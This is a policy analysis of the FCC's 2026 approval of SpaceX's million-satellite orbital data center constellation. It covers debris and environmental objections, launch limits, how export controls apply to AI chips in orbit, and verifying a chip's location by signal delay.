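On November 25, 2026, the FCC authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites, the largest test of national practice so far. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes them as data centers that "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities". SpaceX will avoid county zoning boards, but the federal agencies it must satisfy instead have shown little interest in what the satellites will compute.

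### From application to approval

SpaceX applied on January 30, and on February 4 the FCC's Space Bureau, the staff office that handles satellite licences, invited public comment. According to the FCC's notice, SpaceX asked for waivers of rules including the deployment deadlines, the surety bond and the "processing round", in which rival companies apply for the same frequencies at the same time so that they can share them. SpaceX wanted its application decided separately, and offered to use its frequencies without protection from other operators' interference. It also asked to leave out some of the usual details about its radio beams and orbits.

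Amazon (through its satellite company, Kuiper Systems), the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected to SpaceX's plan. They raised concerns about debris, collisions and harm to astronomy, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Amazon and Viasat compete with Starlink, so they have a commercial reason to slow SpaceX. But Amazon's internet satellites also fly at about 600 kilometers, within the range of altitudes SpaceX requested.

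SpaceX replied on March 16 that Starmind would meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity", and denied that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covered operations in space. The formal exchange of comments ended a week later. Both sides kept lobbying FCC staff for months, which the agency's procedures allowed as long as they disclosed what they said. CSE, an advocacy group for the space environment, answered a later SpaceX submission in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026), dated September 22.

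The FCC decided ten months after the application. Its order, DA 26-1273, is 14 pages long, according to Boucher (2026) in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*. The order covers 67 times as many satellites as were active in May.

### What the FCC approved

The FCC granted most of the request, trimmed some of it and postponed a decision on the rest. The table combines the February notice with CircleID's account of the order, *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

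| Subject | What SpaceX requested | What the FCC decided |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Radio from satellite to ground | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies |
| Radio from ground to satellite | 28.6–29.1 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz, for backup and emergencies |
| Deployment deadlines | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
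| Disposal of some satellites | Permission to use alternatives to reentry | Deferred |

The lower ceiling is the most useful change for safety, because air resistance brings down a dead satellite at 500 kilometers within years, while debris above 1,000 kilometers can stay in orbit for centuries. Within the approved range, SpaceX may use six combinations of altitude and inclination. Boucher reports that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada's RADARSAT satellites, which map sea ice and track ships by radar, also use a dawn-dusk orbit, at about 600 kilometers.

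The FCC was more cautious about Starlink in January, when it authorized 7,500 more satellites but put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. SatNews (2026) reported that the remainder came to 14,988 satellites, all meant for orbits above 600 kilometers. Ten months later, the FCC approved up to a million satellites of a new type in a range that extends 400 kilometers higher.

**Radio.** SpaceX may use its two frequency bands only to track and command Starmind satellites when their lasers fail. It must coordinate with other operators in those bands and immediately stop any signals that cause documented interference. Routine traffic will travel by laser, which the FCC doesn't license, so the FCC's authority over Starmind rests on a radio link that SpaceX hopes to use rarely. An operator whose satellites had no radio could argue that it didn't need an FCC licence for them, but it couldn't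 command a satellite whose laser had failed. The network that carried its results to the ground, such as Starlink, would still need a licence for its own radio links.

SpaceX has to operate one satellite by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. The rule it wanted waived would have given it six years to deploy half of the satellites and nine to deploy them all. The new schedule gives it 12 and 14 years. The schedule's intervals match those the International Telecommunication Union adopted in 2019 for large constellations.

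Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. Regulators set deployment deadlines to stop companies from reserving frequencies they never use, and the usual penalty for missing one is a smaller constellation. SpaceX therefore risks little by falling short. The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, long enough for three generations of satellites with five-year lifespans.

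**Debris.** The FCC (2024) requires operators that let their satellites burn up in the atmosphere to complete disposal within five years of the mission's end. The rule covers every orbit below 2,000 kilometers. SpaceX has asked for an exemption so that it can dispose of some satellites in other ways, and the FCC has not yet decided.

A million satellites that each last five years would mean 200,000 disposals a year, or nearly 550 a day. If 1% of those million failed before they could steer themselves down, 10,000 dead satellites would remain in orbit, two-thirds as many as were active in May 2026. SpaceX may launch thousands of satellites before it comes close to that scale, so the FCC will have some evidence of the actual failure rate if it wants to tighten the conditions later.

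### Environmental and astronomical objections

The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. In response to the approval, the American Astronomical Society argued that the FCC should consider effects on telescopes "in the absence of another licensing agency that can take these concerns into account". The astronomers have a point, because no other US agency licenses a satellite's brightness. A satellite in constant sunlight can reflect light toward an observatory whenever it is above the horizon at night.

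The atmospheric objection is at least as serious. Estimates from Musk and Forethought put the satellite mass needed for each kilowatt of chips at between 10 and 41 kilograms. At those masses, the full constellation would burn up between 240,000 and nearly a million tons of material a year, or roughly 660 to 2,700 tons a day. Most estimates of the natural fall of meteoroids are in the tens of tons a day, and satellites contain far more aluminum than meteoroids do. Scientists are still working out how aluminum affects the ozone layer, so it's hard to tell whether the harm would be slight or severe. An environmental review before the plan was approved would have been the obvious way to find out more.

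The FCC had removed the procedure for such a review two months earlier. SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported the vote on October 1, while SpaceX's application was pending. Opponents consider this illegal. In Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX’s 1 Million Data Center* (2026), Jan Hasselman of the environmental law group Earthjustice argues that the law requires the FCC to consider "all the risks and impacts of these proposals". Tim Whitehouse, who directs Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, calls the approval "reckless".

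The FCC has not always defined its powers so narrowly. When it licensed 7,500 Starlink satellites in 2022, it required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation on reducing their effect on optical telescopes. It also regulates orbital debris, which the Communications Act, the law that created the FCC, never mentions. TechFreedom (2024), a Washington think tank skeptical of regulation, told the FCC that its authority over debris "remains in question" and accused it of ignoring warnings of overreach. The comment is dated one day before the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, a decision that strengthened TechFreedom's argument.

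If the FCC's general duty to serve the public interest lets it regulate debris, it is hard to see why the same duty doesn't let it consider the atmosphere. One can defend the distinction on the ground that debris, unlike a bright sky, can destroy communications satellites. If a court decided that the duty covers neither debris nor the atmosphere, the United States would have no general debris rules for private satellites.

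Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks* that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the approval. The "DA" in the order's number stands for delegated authority, which means staff issued the order without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it and must do so before they can go to court.

The precedents favor SpaceX. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed Viasat's environmental case against Starlink because Viasat couldn't show the kind of injury it needed to sue. In 2024 the same court rejected a dark-sky group's challenge and upheld the FCC's decision to license more Starlink satellites without a full environmental study. In the 2024 case, though, the FCC had considered the environmental objections and found them too weak to justify a study. The FCC now says it has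 no power to consider such objections, and judges can decide that legal question for themselves.

### No conditions on AI

None of the conditions that CircleID, EconoTimes and Newsweek describe concerns AI models, data or customers. The February notice didn't raise those subjects either. It asked for comments on the application and on waivers related to frequencies, deadlines, the bond and technical paperwork. The conditions described would apply in the same way whether SpaceX used the constellation to train a model, answer chatbot requests or rent chips to a foreign company.

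The FCC presented the approval as AI policy. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The FCC counted the benefits of AI in the project's favor without examining the risks of AI. The agency has no staff or legal mandate for judging AI models, and a licence for backup radio would be a strange place to start doing so. Still, one could reasonably ask why it treated AI's benefits as relevant to the public interest but not its dangers.

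The conditions give the government a little information about compute. Every January and July, SpaceX must report how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth during the reporting period and how many it has removed. It already files similar reports for Starlink, including one for December 2025 to May 2026. If every satellite were an AI1, a regulator could multiply the number in service by 120 kilowatts to roughly estimate the constellation's total power. This method would stop working as the hardware changed, because SpaceX plans to use different versions of the satellite in different orbits. The FCC could fix this by also asking for the power available for computing on each version.

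### Which agency licenses what

The United States has no single licence for operating in space. Congress gave different agencies the power to license particular activities as they became common, and together these licences are supposed to meet the country's treaty duty to authorize and supervise private companies.

| Activity | Agency | What it considers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Public safety, effects around the launch site, some risks from the payload |
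| Radio links | FCC | Interference, use of frequencies, debris |
| Imaging the Earth | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | What the sensors can see and who gets the images |
| Running AI models in orbit | None | Nothing |

NOAA's licensing of Earth imaging affects only some orbital computing. Capella Space needs a licence for the radar satellites whose images Starcloud-1 processes. A satellite that processes queries from people on the ground does not need to take images of the Earth, so its operator does not need a NOAA licence. The FAA licenses the return of vehicles built to survive reentry, such as crew capsules, but not satellites that burn up. The FCC's contested debris rules are therefore the main control on disposal.

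The FAA's payload review could matter more for AI. Before a launch, the agency can block a payload that would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's treaty obligations. The review excludes matters that the FCC or the Commerce Department already regulates, but neither agency decides whether a company may run a particular model in orbit. The government could therefore use the review to ask about a satellite's chips, owners and intended customers. It couldn't easily use the review to control which models the satellite runs, because operators can upload new ones after launch.

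Several new kinds of space business fall into the same gap. Reflect Orbital, an American startup, wants to use mirrors in orbit to light parts of the Earth at night. The FCC approved the company's prototype, and CSE lists a statement on that approval among its public comments. Reflect Orbital needed the FCC's permission for its radio, but no US agency licenses the lighting itself. Congress has considered bills that would cover such cases by creating a mission authorization, a licence for what a spacecraft does in orbit.

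No federal agency licenses AI models before they run, whether in orbit or on the ground, so most of the regulatory gap for orbital data centers already exists for data centers on the ground in the United States. However, the Outer Space Treaty's duty of supervision applies only to the ones in orbit.

### The limit on launches

The tightest legal limit on orbital computing in the United States is the number of times Starship may fly. The current total is 145 launches a year, with 25 from SpaceX's Starbase in Texas, 44 from Launch Complex 39A at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and 76 from a pad at nearby Cape Canaveral. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* reports the Kennedy approval alongside the FCC's notice on Starmind. Although the FCC considers environmental review unnecessary for the satellites, the launch limits come from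 environmental reviews of noise, wildlife, road and beach closures, and disruption to air traffic.

Forethought equates 145 launches with about half a gigawatt of computing a year. The arithmetic is:

145 launches × 150 tons ÷ 41 kilograms per kilowatt ≈ 0.53 gigawatts

The FCC's authorization covers far more. A million AI1 satellites would use 120 gigawatts for computing, and launching them at that rate would take more than 200 years, even if none needed replacing. With Musk's estimate of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, 145 launches a year could carry about 2.2 gigawatts, and launching the full constellation would still take 55 years. These figures also assume that Starship carries nothing else, although SpaceX needs it for Starlink and NASA's Moon missions.

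Meeting the FCC's deadlines would require many more launches than the FAA now allows. Forethought estimates that each AI1 satellite weighs about five tons, which means a Starship could carry 30. If SpaceX starts in late 2027, it would need about 410 flights a year to have 100,000 satellites in orbit by November 2035. Expanding the constellation from 500,000 to a million satellites in the last two years of the schedule would take about 8,200 flights a year, or 22 a day. Lighter satellites would reduce that rate to about 2,000 flights a year.

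The launch cap can be raised or worked around, since SpaceX can apply for more launches or build more pads. An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to speed up launch licensing and cut environmental reviews, and CSE lists a comment on a 2026 FAA proposal to waive environmental rules at launch sites. But a government that wanted to slow orbital computing could decline to raise the cap, without having to revoke the FCC licence.

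### Compared with a data center on the ground

A developer who wants to build a large data center in the United States usually starts with a city or county, which decides whether the land can be used for one. A state or local agency issues air pollution permits for the turbines and backup generators. The local utility agrees to connect the site, often after building new lines, and the state's utility commission may spread the cost of those lines over all customers' bills. Residents can object at most of these stages, and the federal government often plays only a small part.

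xAI's Memphis site shows both the strength and the limits of this system. Environmental groups accused the company of running as many as 35 gas turbines without the permits they needed. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15. Local regulators had a say, but only after xAI had built the data center and started using it.

Opposition elsewhere has been more effective. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Counties in several states have adopted temporary moratoria. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers until the country has stronger safeguards. A moratorium that covered only buildings on land would give developers a much stronger reason to move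 to orbit. Congress could avoid this by defining a data center by its computing power and including satellites.

Residents who could oppose a data center in their town have no similar say over one in orbit. A satellite doesn't raise anyone's electricity bill or use a town's water, so many local objections lose both their basis and their legal force. Objections about noise and closed beaches come instead from towns near launch sites. SpaceX has an unusual advantage in local politics in Texas, where voters around its launch site, most of them company employees or their relatives, incorporated the area as a city called Starbase in May 2025. Satellite factories and ground stations also need local permits, but they are smaller and less unpopular than a gigawatt data center, and Starmind can use Starlink's existing ground stations.

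An orbital operator mostly exchanges local regulation for federal regulation. Matching the capacity in the FCC order on the ground would take about 120 one-gigawatt sites, each with its own hearings and permits. SpaceX got its authorization from one office in ten months. Operating in orbit also makes a company more dependent on the federal government, because an American launch company has no alternative to the FAA, while a developer that loses a zoning vote can try the next county.

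County boards consider traffic, noise and water, not the size of a training run or whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon. Local permitting therefore slows the growth of compute without checking how anyone uses it. A developer that moves to orbit avoids this delay, but it may not be escaping AI governance, since local officials weren't overseeing its models. The delay still has some value to people who want AI development to go more slowly for any reason.

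### Other applicants and other governments

The FCC has approved only SpaceX's orbital data centers. EconoTimes reports that the agency is still reviewing the other proposals and will decide on them under its regular procedures. Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space have together asked for another 159,600 satellites, and CSE has filed comments on an application from Orbital Compute. Many of these satellites would share the popular dawn-dusk orbits. If the FCC considers each constellation separately, it could approve several that are acceptable individually but would crowd those orbits when combined.

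New FCC rules may help a little with crowding in orbit. In July the FCC replaced much of its satellite licensing code. According to the FCC (2026), the new code removes many requirements but makes operators share data on their satellites' locations. Operators need that data to avoid collisions, though it doesn't determine how many satellites an orbit can safely hold.

A company that dislikes American conditions could seek a licence abroad, as SpaceX reminded the FCC in its March reply. But a foreign-licensed satellite that communicates by radio with the United States still needs the FCC's permission to access the American market, and generally has to meet similar technical and debris standards. Laser links complicate this, because a foreign computing satellite could pass its results to Starlink without ever sending a radio signal to an American antenna. The FCC would then have to regulate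 the connection through Starlink's licence.

The FCC may soon change how it treats foreign satellite operators. The day before publishing *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation of Up to One Million Orbital Data* (2026), SatNews reported that the FCC was moving to "mirror" foreign satellite rules, with a vote due in December. If mirroring means treating foreign companies as their governments treat American ones, the rule would be a tool for trade disputes. It would discourage other countries from imposing burdensome rules on Starmind, but it wouldn't set a common minimum standard for supervising orbital computing.

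The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. Most of its rules would apply from 2030 if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. The act would cover European operators and foreign ones that provide space services in the EU, with stricter duties for very large constellations. Operators would have to limit debris, protect their systems against cyberattacks and calculate their environmental footprint, which the US Federal Communications Commission says it can't consider. The US government has objected to the burden on American companies. The act would regulate satellites and the services they provide, not AI models, so its main effect on an orbital data center would be to restore some of the environmental scrutiny that SpaceX avoided in the United States.

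China regulates commercial launches mainly through interim rules from 2002. Companies apply to the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense for launch permits, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles their frequencies. The process includes a national security review, and the government has a much closer relationship with applicants than the FCC has with SpaceX. The Three-Body constellation's partners include Zhejiang Lab, a research institute the provincial government helped to found. Chinese officials probably know a good deal about what the constellation's satellites compute, but they don't have to publish it, and other governments can learn almost nothing from an approval about how the satellites will be used.

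## How export controls apply to chips in orbit

The FCC approved Starmind without setting conditions on whose chips it would carry or who could rent them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers both matters when a company sends AI chips abroad. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods with possible military uses and require a licence to export many of them. Its chip rules are probably the strongest compute governance any government has in force. But they depend on a chip being exported, and American law does not treat a launch as an export.

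### Which chips and buyers need a licence

The United States introduced its chip controls on October 7, 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The revised rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

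989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Controls on data-center chips start at a total processing performance of 4,800, or lower for small chips with high performance for their area. Google's Trillium and the Rubin chips that SpaceX plans to fly are both far above that threshold. Factories in Taiwan make most such chips, but the regulations still apply because the factories use American technology. BIS kept this worldwide reach in its latest rule, which took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

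Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. The embargoed countries, listed as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. Selling controlled chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway therefore requires a licence. Some exporters thought this requirement had lapsed in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader framework that had absorbed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance on May 31 that it had not, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers.

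The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It restores older requirements for other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. American companies can still send chips to their own sites in the five newly listed countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

### An American company launching from the United States

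The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* excludes "launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space". BIS changed other provisions of Part 734 in November 2026, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention launches. The State Department's rules on arms exports, which cover military satellites, contain the same exclusion in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

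BIS could remove the exclusion only if Congress changed the federal statute on commercial launches, which also provides that launching a payload does not make it an export.

SpaceX can therefore buy Rubin chips in the United States and launch them from Texas or Florida without a chip export licence, even though the satellites will pass over China several times a day. The law treats these chips like those in a Virginia data center. This makes some sense, because a chip in orbit hasn't arrived in another country and nobody there can remove it from the satellite. But no export rule requires a report to BIS when a rack goes into orbit, whereas the exporter would have to report the same rack if it went to a SpaceX data center in Brazil. Congress or BIS could ask for a report on launches without treating them as exports.

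The exclusion covers only the launch. If an American company ships a satellite to New Zealand for launch, the shipment is an export to New Zealand. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer in Texas also counts as an export, even if launching the finished satellite requires no export licence.

Since October 2024, BIS has treated a shipment to a launch platform in international waters as an export to the country that owns, controls or uses the platform, according to *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* (2024). The same test could work for satellites after launch, but the rules on sales in orbit are narrower.

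### Selling an American satellite after launch

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person in the United States exports a spacecraft by transferring its registration, control or ownership to a person in, or a national of, a D:5 country such as China, even if the spacecraft doesn't move. An American company that sold a satellite to a buyer in Shanghai, or gave a Shanghai company control of one, would need a licence just as if it had shipped the satellite to China. A separate definition covers sellers outside the United States. CustomsMobile's *15 CFR 734.13* shows the same wording as the Bureau's text in February 2026.

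For most spacecraft, the definition leaves out buyers in every other country. Chips on the ground and chips in orbit therefore get different treatment:

| Buyer | Chips shipped to the buyer | Satellite with the same chips, sold in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| British company | No licence for the chips | Not an export |
| Malaysian company | Licence needed | Not an export |
| Emirati company | Licence needed | Not an export |
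| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed | Unclear |
| Company in China | Licence needed | Export; licence needed |

Under this wording, an Emirati investor that couldn't get a licence for 10,000 Rubin chips could buy 140 American satellites that carried them. The sale could happen in orbit, but the investor could also own the satellites while an American contractor built and launched them in Texas, because a transfer of ownership in the United States counts as an export only if the new owner is in or from a D:5 country.

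The subsidiary's case is unclear because the two sets of rules define buyers differently. The chip rules classify a company by its headquarters and ultimate parent. The spacecraft rule refers to a "national" of a D:5 country, and a company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. BIS could argue that selling to the subsidiary gives control to its parent in China. An exporter would be unwise to assume that argument would fail, but BIS could remove the doubt by using the headquarters test in both sets of rules.

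BIS is already stricter about satellites that service or assemble other satellites. Transferring one to a person in any other country is an export. A robot that refuels satellites is therefore under tighter control in orbit than a rack of 72 Rubin chips. BIS wrote the definition in 2016, when a foreign buyer would not have wanted a satellite's computer for its own sake. It has had little reason to reconsider since, because nobody has yet sold an orbital data center.

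The buyer would also need software, manuals and training to operate the satellite. BIS controls spacecraft technology separately. It relaxed its rules on space parts for about 40 countries in 2024, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS and DDTC Announce New Rules to Modernize Space-Related Export Controls* (2024), but the seller might still need a licence to provide the software, manuals or training. The licence application would give BIS a chance to ask about the chips. The buyer could avoid needing the licence by paying the American seller to keep operating the satellite.

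### A Chinese company renting American chips in orbit

For many years, BIS regarded renting out computing power as a service that its regulations didn't cover. It took this position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

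The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to advanced chips by controlling their supply to data center operators. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. A data center that starts providing such computing later also needs a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

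The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in about a year. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips abroad for a lot of inference and for medium-sized training runs, but not enough to train the largest models.

One AI1 satellite would come close to this limit by itself. Nvidia rates the rack it is adapting for AI1 at 2.5 exaflops for training and 3.6 for inference, both with four-bit numbers. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, so the rack's TPP is 10 million or 14.4 million, depending on which figure BIS would accept. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share their work and data over a network. Satellites connected by lasers fit this description reasonably well, so two of them working only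 for Chinese customers would be over the limit with either figure.

It is uncertain whether a satellite counts as a data center under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licence requirement. BIS applies the requirement to data centers "wherever located", which seems broad enough to include orbit, but it also calls them "overseas" and "foreign", words that normally refer to places on Earth. Satellite operators can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could ask BIS to state whether the rule covers them.

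Even if the answer is yes, the rule would not cover most American satellites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the licence for an export, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. If SpaceX buys chips from Nvidia in the United States, launches them from Texas and rents them to a company in Beijing, none of those things happens. The same is true if the Beijing company rents chips in Virginia. BIS states in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers "in third countries". The rule wasn't meant to control what American companies rent out from home, although separate rules prohibit Americans from supporting foreign weapons programs or military intelligence without a licence.

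Moving chips from Virginia to orbit doesn't change a Chinese tenant's rights. On this reading, a tenant that can no longer rent a large cluster in Malaysia can still rent one on an American satellite. But if the contract gave the tenant command of the whole satellite, BIS could treat that as a transfer of control to a Chinese company, which is an export. BIS hasn't explained whether exclusive use of a satellite's chips, without the power to steer the satellite, would also count as control.

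**Satellites with foreign owners.** A European company that imported Nvidia's chips and launched them from French Guiana would face tighter rules. Nvidia would be exporting the chips to Europe, so it would need a licence if it knew the satellites would serve Chinese companies above the limit. The European company couldn't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts, because BIS has ruled it out for these cases. The exemption would rarely have helped anyway, because it generally allows up to 25% American content by value, and chips make up 73% of the cost of an orbital data center in Forethought's median scenario.

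Suppose the European company took on Chinese customers only after launch. If the data center were in Germany, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer within Germany and require a licence. A satellite isn't within any foreign country, so this part of the rule is hard to apply to it. BIS could still refuse the company future exports, which would be a serious threat to an operator that had to replace its satellites every five years.

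Congress could avoid the question of where the chips are by regulating remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. If it became law, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over a network, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. That power would cover American chips in Virginia, Malaysia or orbit, but BIS would still have to write rules to use it. The bill lapses if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

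### Controlled chips on a Chinese satellite

When a Chinese company builds its own satellite, American export controls treat the satellite the same as a warehouse in Shenzhen. The controls apply while the chips are still on the ground, and anyone who sells the company controlled chips, in China or elsewhere, needs a licence. If the company smuggles them in, the offense is complete before launch, and anyone who later services the chips knowing they were smuggled may commit another.

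Some chips can reach China legally. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence for chips like Nvidia's H200. BIS now reviews applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Under the conditions listed in the Federal Register, a supplier may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and the Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese satellite operator could apply on these terms, but it would have trouble if its project seemed to have military uses, as the Three-Body constellation does.

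Export licences are harder to enforce when the chips are in orbit. Officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes visit foreign buyers to check that chips are where they should be, although in China they need the government's cooperation. They could count the chips in a satellite before launch but not afterward. If the operator broke its promise to screen customers, BIS would have to rely on records, informants or intelligence to find out, and could then refuse the next licence.

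Far more computing power evades the controls on the ground than is likely to in orbit for some time. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is as much computing power as 12,500 AI1 satellites would provide. Launching that many would take nearly three years of Starship flights at the current American limit, assuming Forethought's satellite mass. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese AI companies to respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them overseas. Orbit suits running models better than training them, so these companies could become interested in American satellites as orbital capacity grows.

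**Launching from China.** A company that wanted to put American chips on a Chinese rocket would first have to ship them to China, which counts as an export and needs a chip licence even if the chips would spend only two weeks there. Congress's defense law for 2013 also bars exports of American satellites and related parts for launch in China unless the president grants a waiver. Mannino and Perry (2026) note in *U.S. space export controls* that BIS kept the licence requirements for China and Russia when it relaxed its space rules for allies in 2024. Commercial operators outside China that use American chips are therefore likely to stay dependent on SpaceX and its few Western competitors.

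None of these rules prevents China from launching its own chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably broken American export rules by using American technology to make its most advanced AI chips, and that companies anywhere could break the rules by using those chips. Foreign companies may take the warning seriously, but it has little effect on a Chinese company that buys chips from Huawei and launches them on a Chinese rocket. The controls can still limit the constellation indirectly, because they restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need to make good chips in large numbers.

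The United States doesn't currently restrict exports of model weights the way it restricts exports of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, would have controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but the bureau never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. An American developer can therefore generally upload its model to an Emirati-owned satellite without a licence for the weights.

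By contrast, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use the models through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could thus let users in Brazil query a model on a Chinese satellite without an export licence. If the company rented an American satellite instead, it would have to load its model on board, and the ministry would need to decide whether that counts as deploying it overseas. The draft exempts technology already available as open source, so the question wouldn't arise for models that Chinese companies have released publicly.

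### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

BIS often can't tell whether a chip has stayed with the company that bought it. One proposed solution is to have the chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it and returns the result at once. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip:

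maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server sets an upper limit on the distance between them, because the chip can delay its reply but can't send it early. On the ground, a quick reply to a server in Frankfurt shows that a chip isn't in China. Signals in fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and take indirect routes, so the location estimate is accurate to hundreds of kilometers at best, which is often enough to identify a country. In December 2025, Nvidia presented optional software that works on this principle.

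Consider a chip on a satellite 550 kilometers up and moving at 7.6 kilometers per second. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so when the satellite is directly above the server, the shortest possible round trip is

2 × 550 ÷ 300 ≈ 3.7 milliseconds

In that time the satellite moves only 28 meters, too little to meaningfully affect the measurement. If the chip takes an extra millisecond to sign its answer, the maximum distance grows by 150 kilometers. When the satellite is near the horizon, about 2,700 kilometers from the server, the round trip takes at least 18 milliseconds.

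Quick replies to two distant servers can show that a chip is in orbit, unless someone has copied its secret key. One reply isn't enough, because a chip in a building 100 kilometers from the server could wait and reply after 3.7 milliseconds, just as a chip in orbit would. Twenty minutes after the first reply, the satellite will be above a point about 8,400 kilometers away along the ground. If the chip replies to a second server there in 3.7 milliseconds, it must have been within 550 kilometers of each server at the right time, so it must have traveled at least 6,700 kilometers in a straight line, at an average of 20,000 kilometers per hour. No truck or aircraft could have carried it that fast.

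This test would catch a company that bought chips for a satellite and sent them to a data center in China instead. It would be harder to run on SpaceX's satellites, which will normally communicate through Starlink. If a message traveled 5,000 kilometers through other satellites, the round trip would take at least 33 milliseconds and would prove only that the chip was within 5,000 kilometers of the server. The test needs a direct link, but Starmind's radios are only for backup, so SpaceX would need a laser station on the ground or a change to its FCC licence.

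A satellite's location is also a much weaker indicator of who controls its chips than a building's location is. A chip in a Frankfurt data center will probably still be there next week, under the same owner and German law, but a chip orbiting above Frankfurt could be over China half an hour later with no change in its owner or users. If exporters required chips to switch off inside China, an American satellite could needlessly lose its computing several times a day, while a Chinese tenant could still use it from an office in Singapore.

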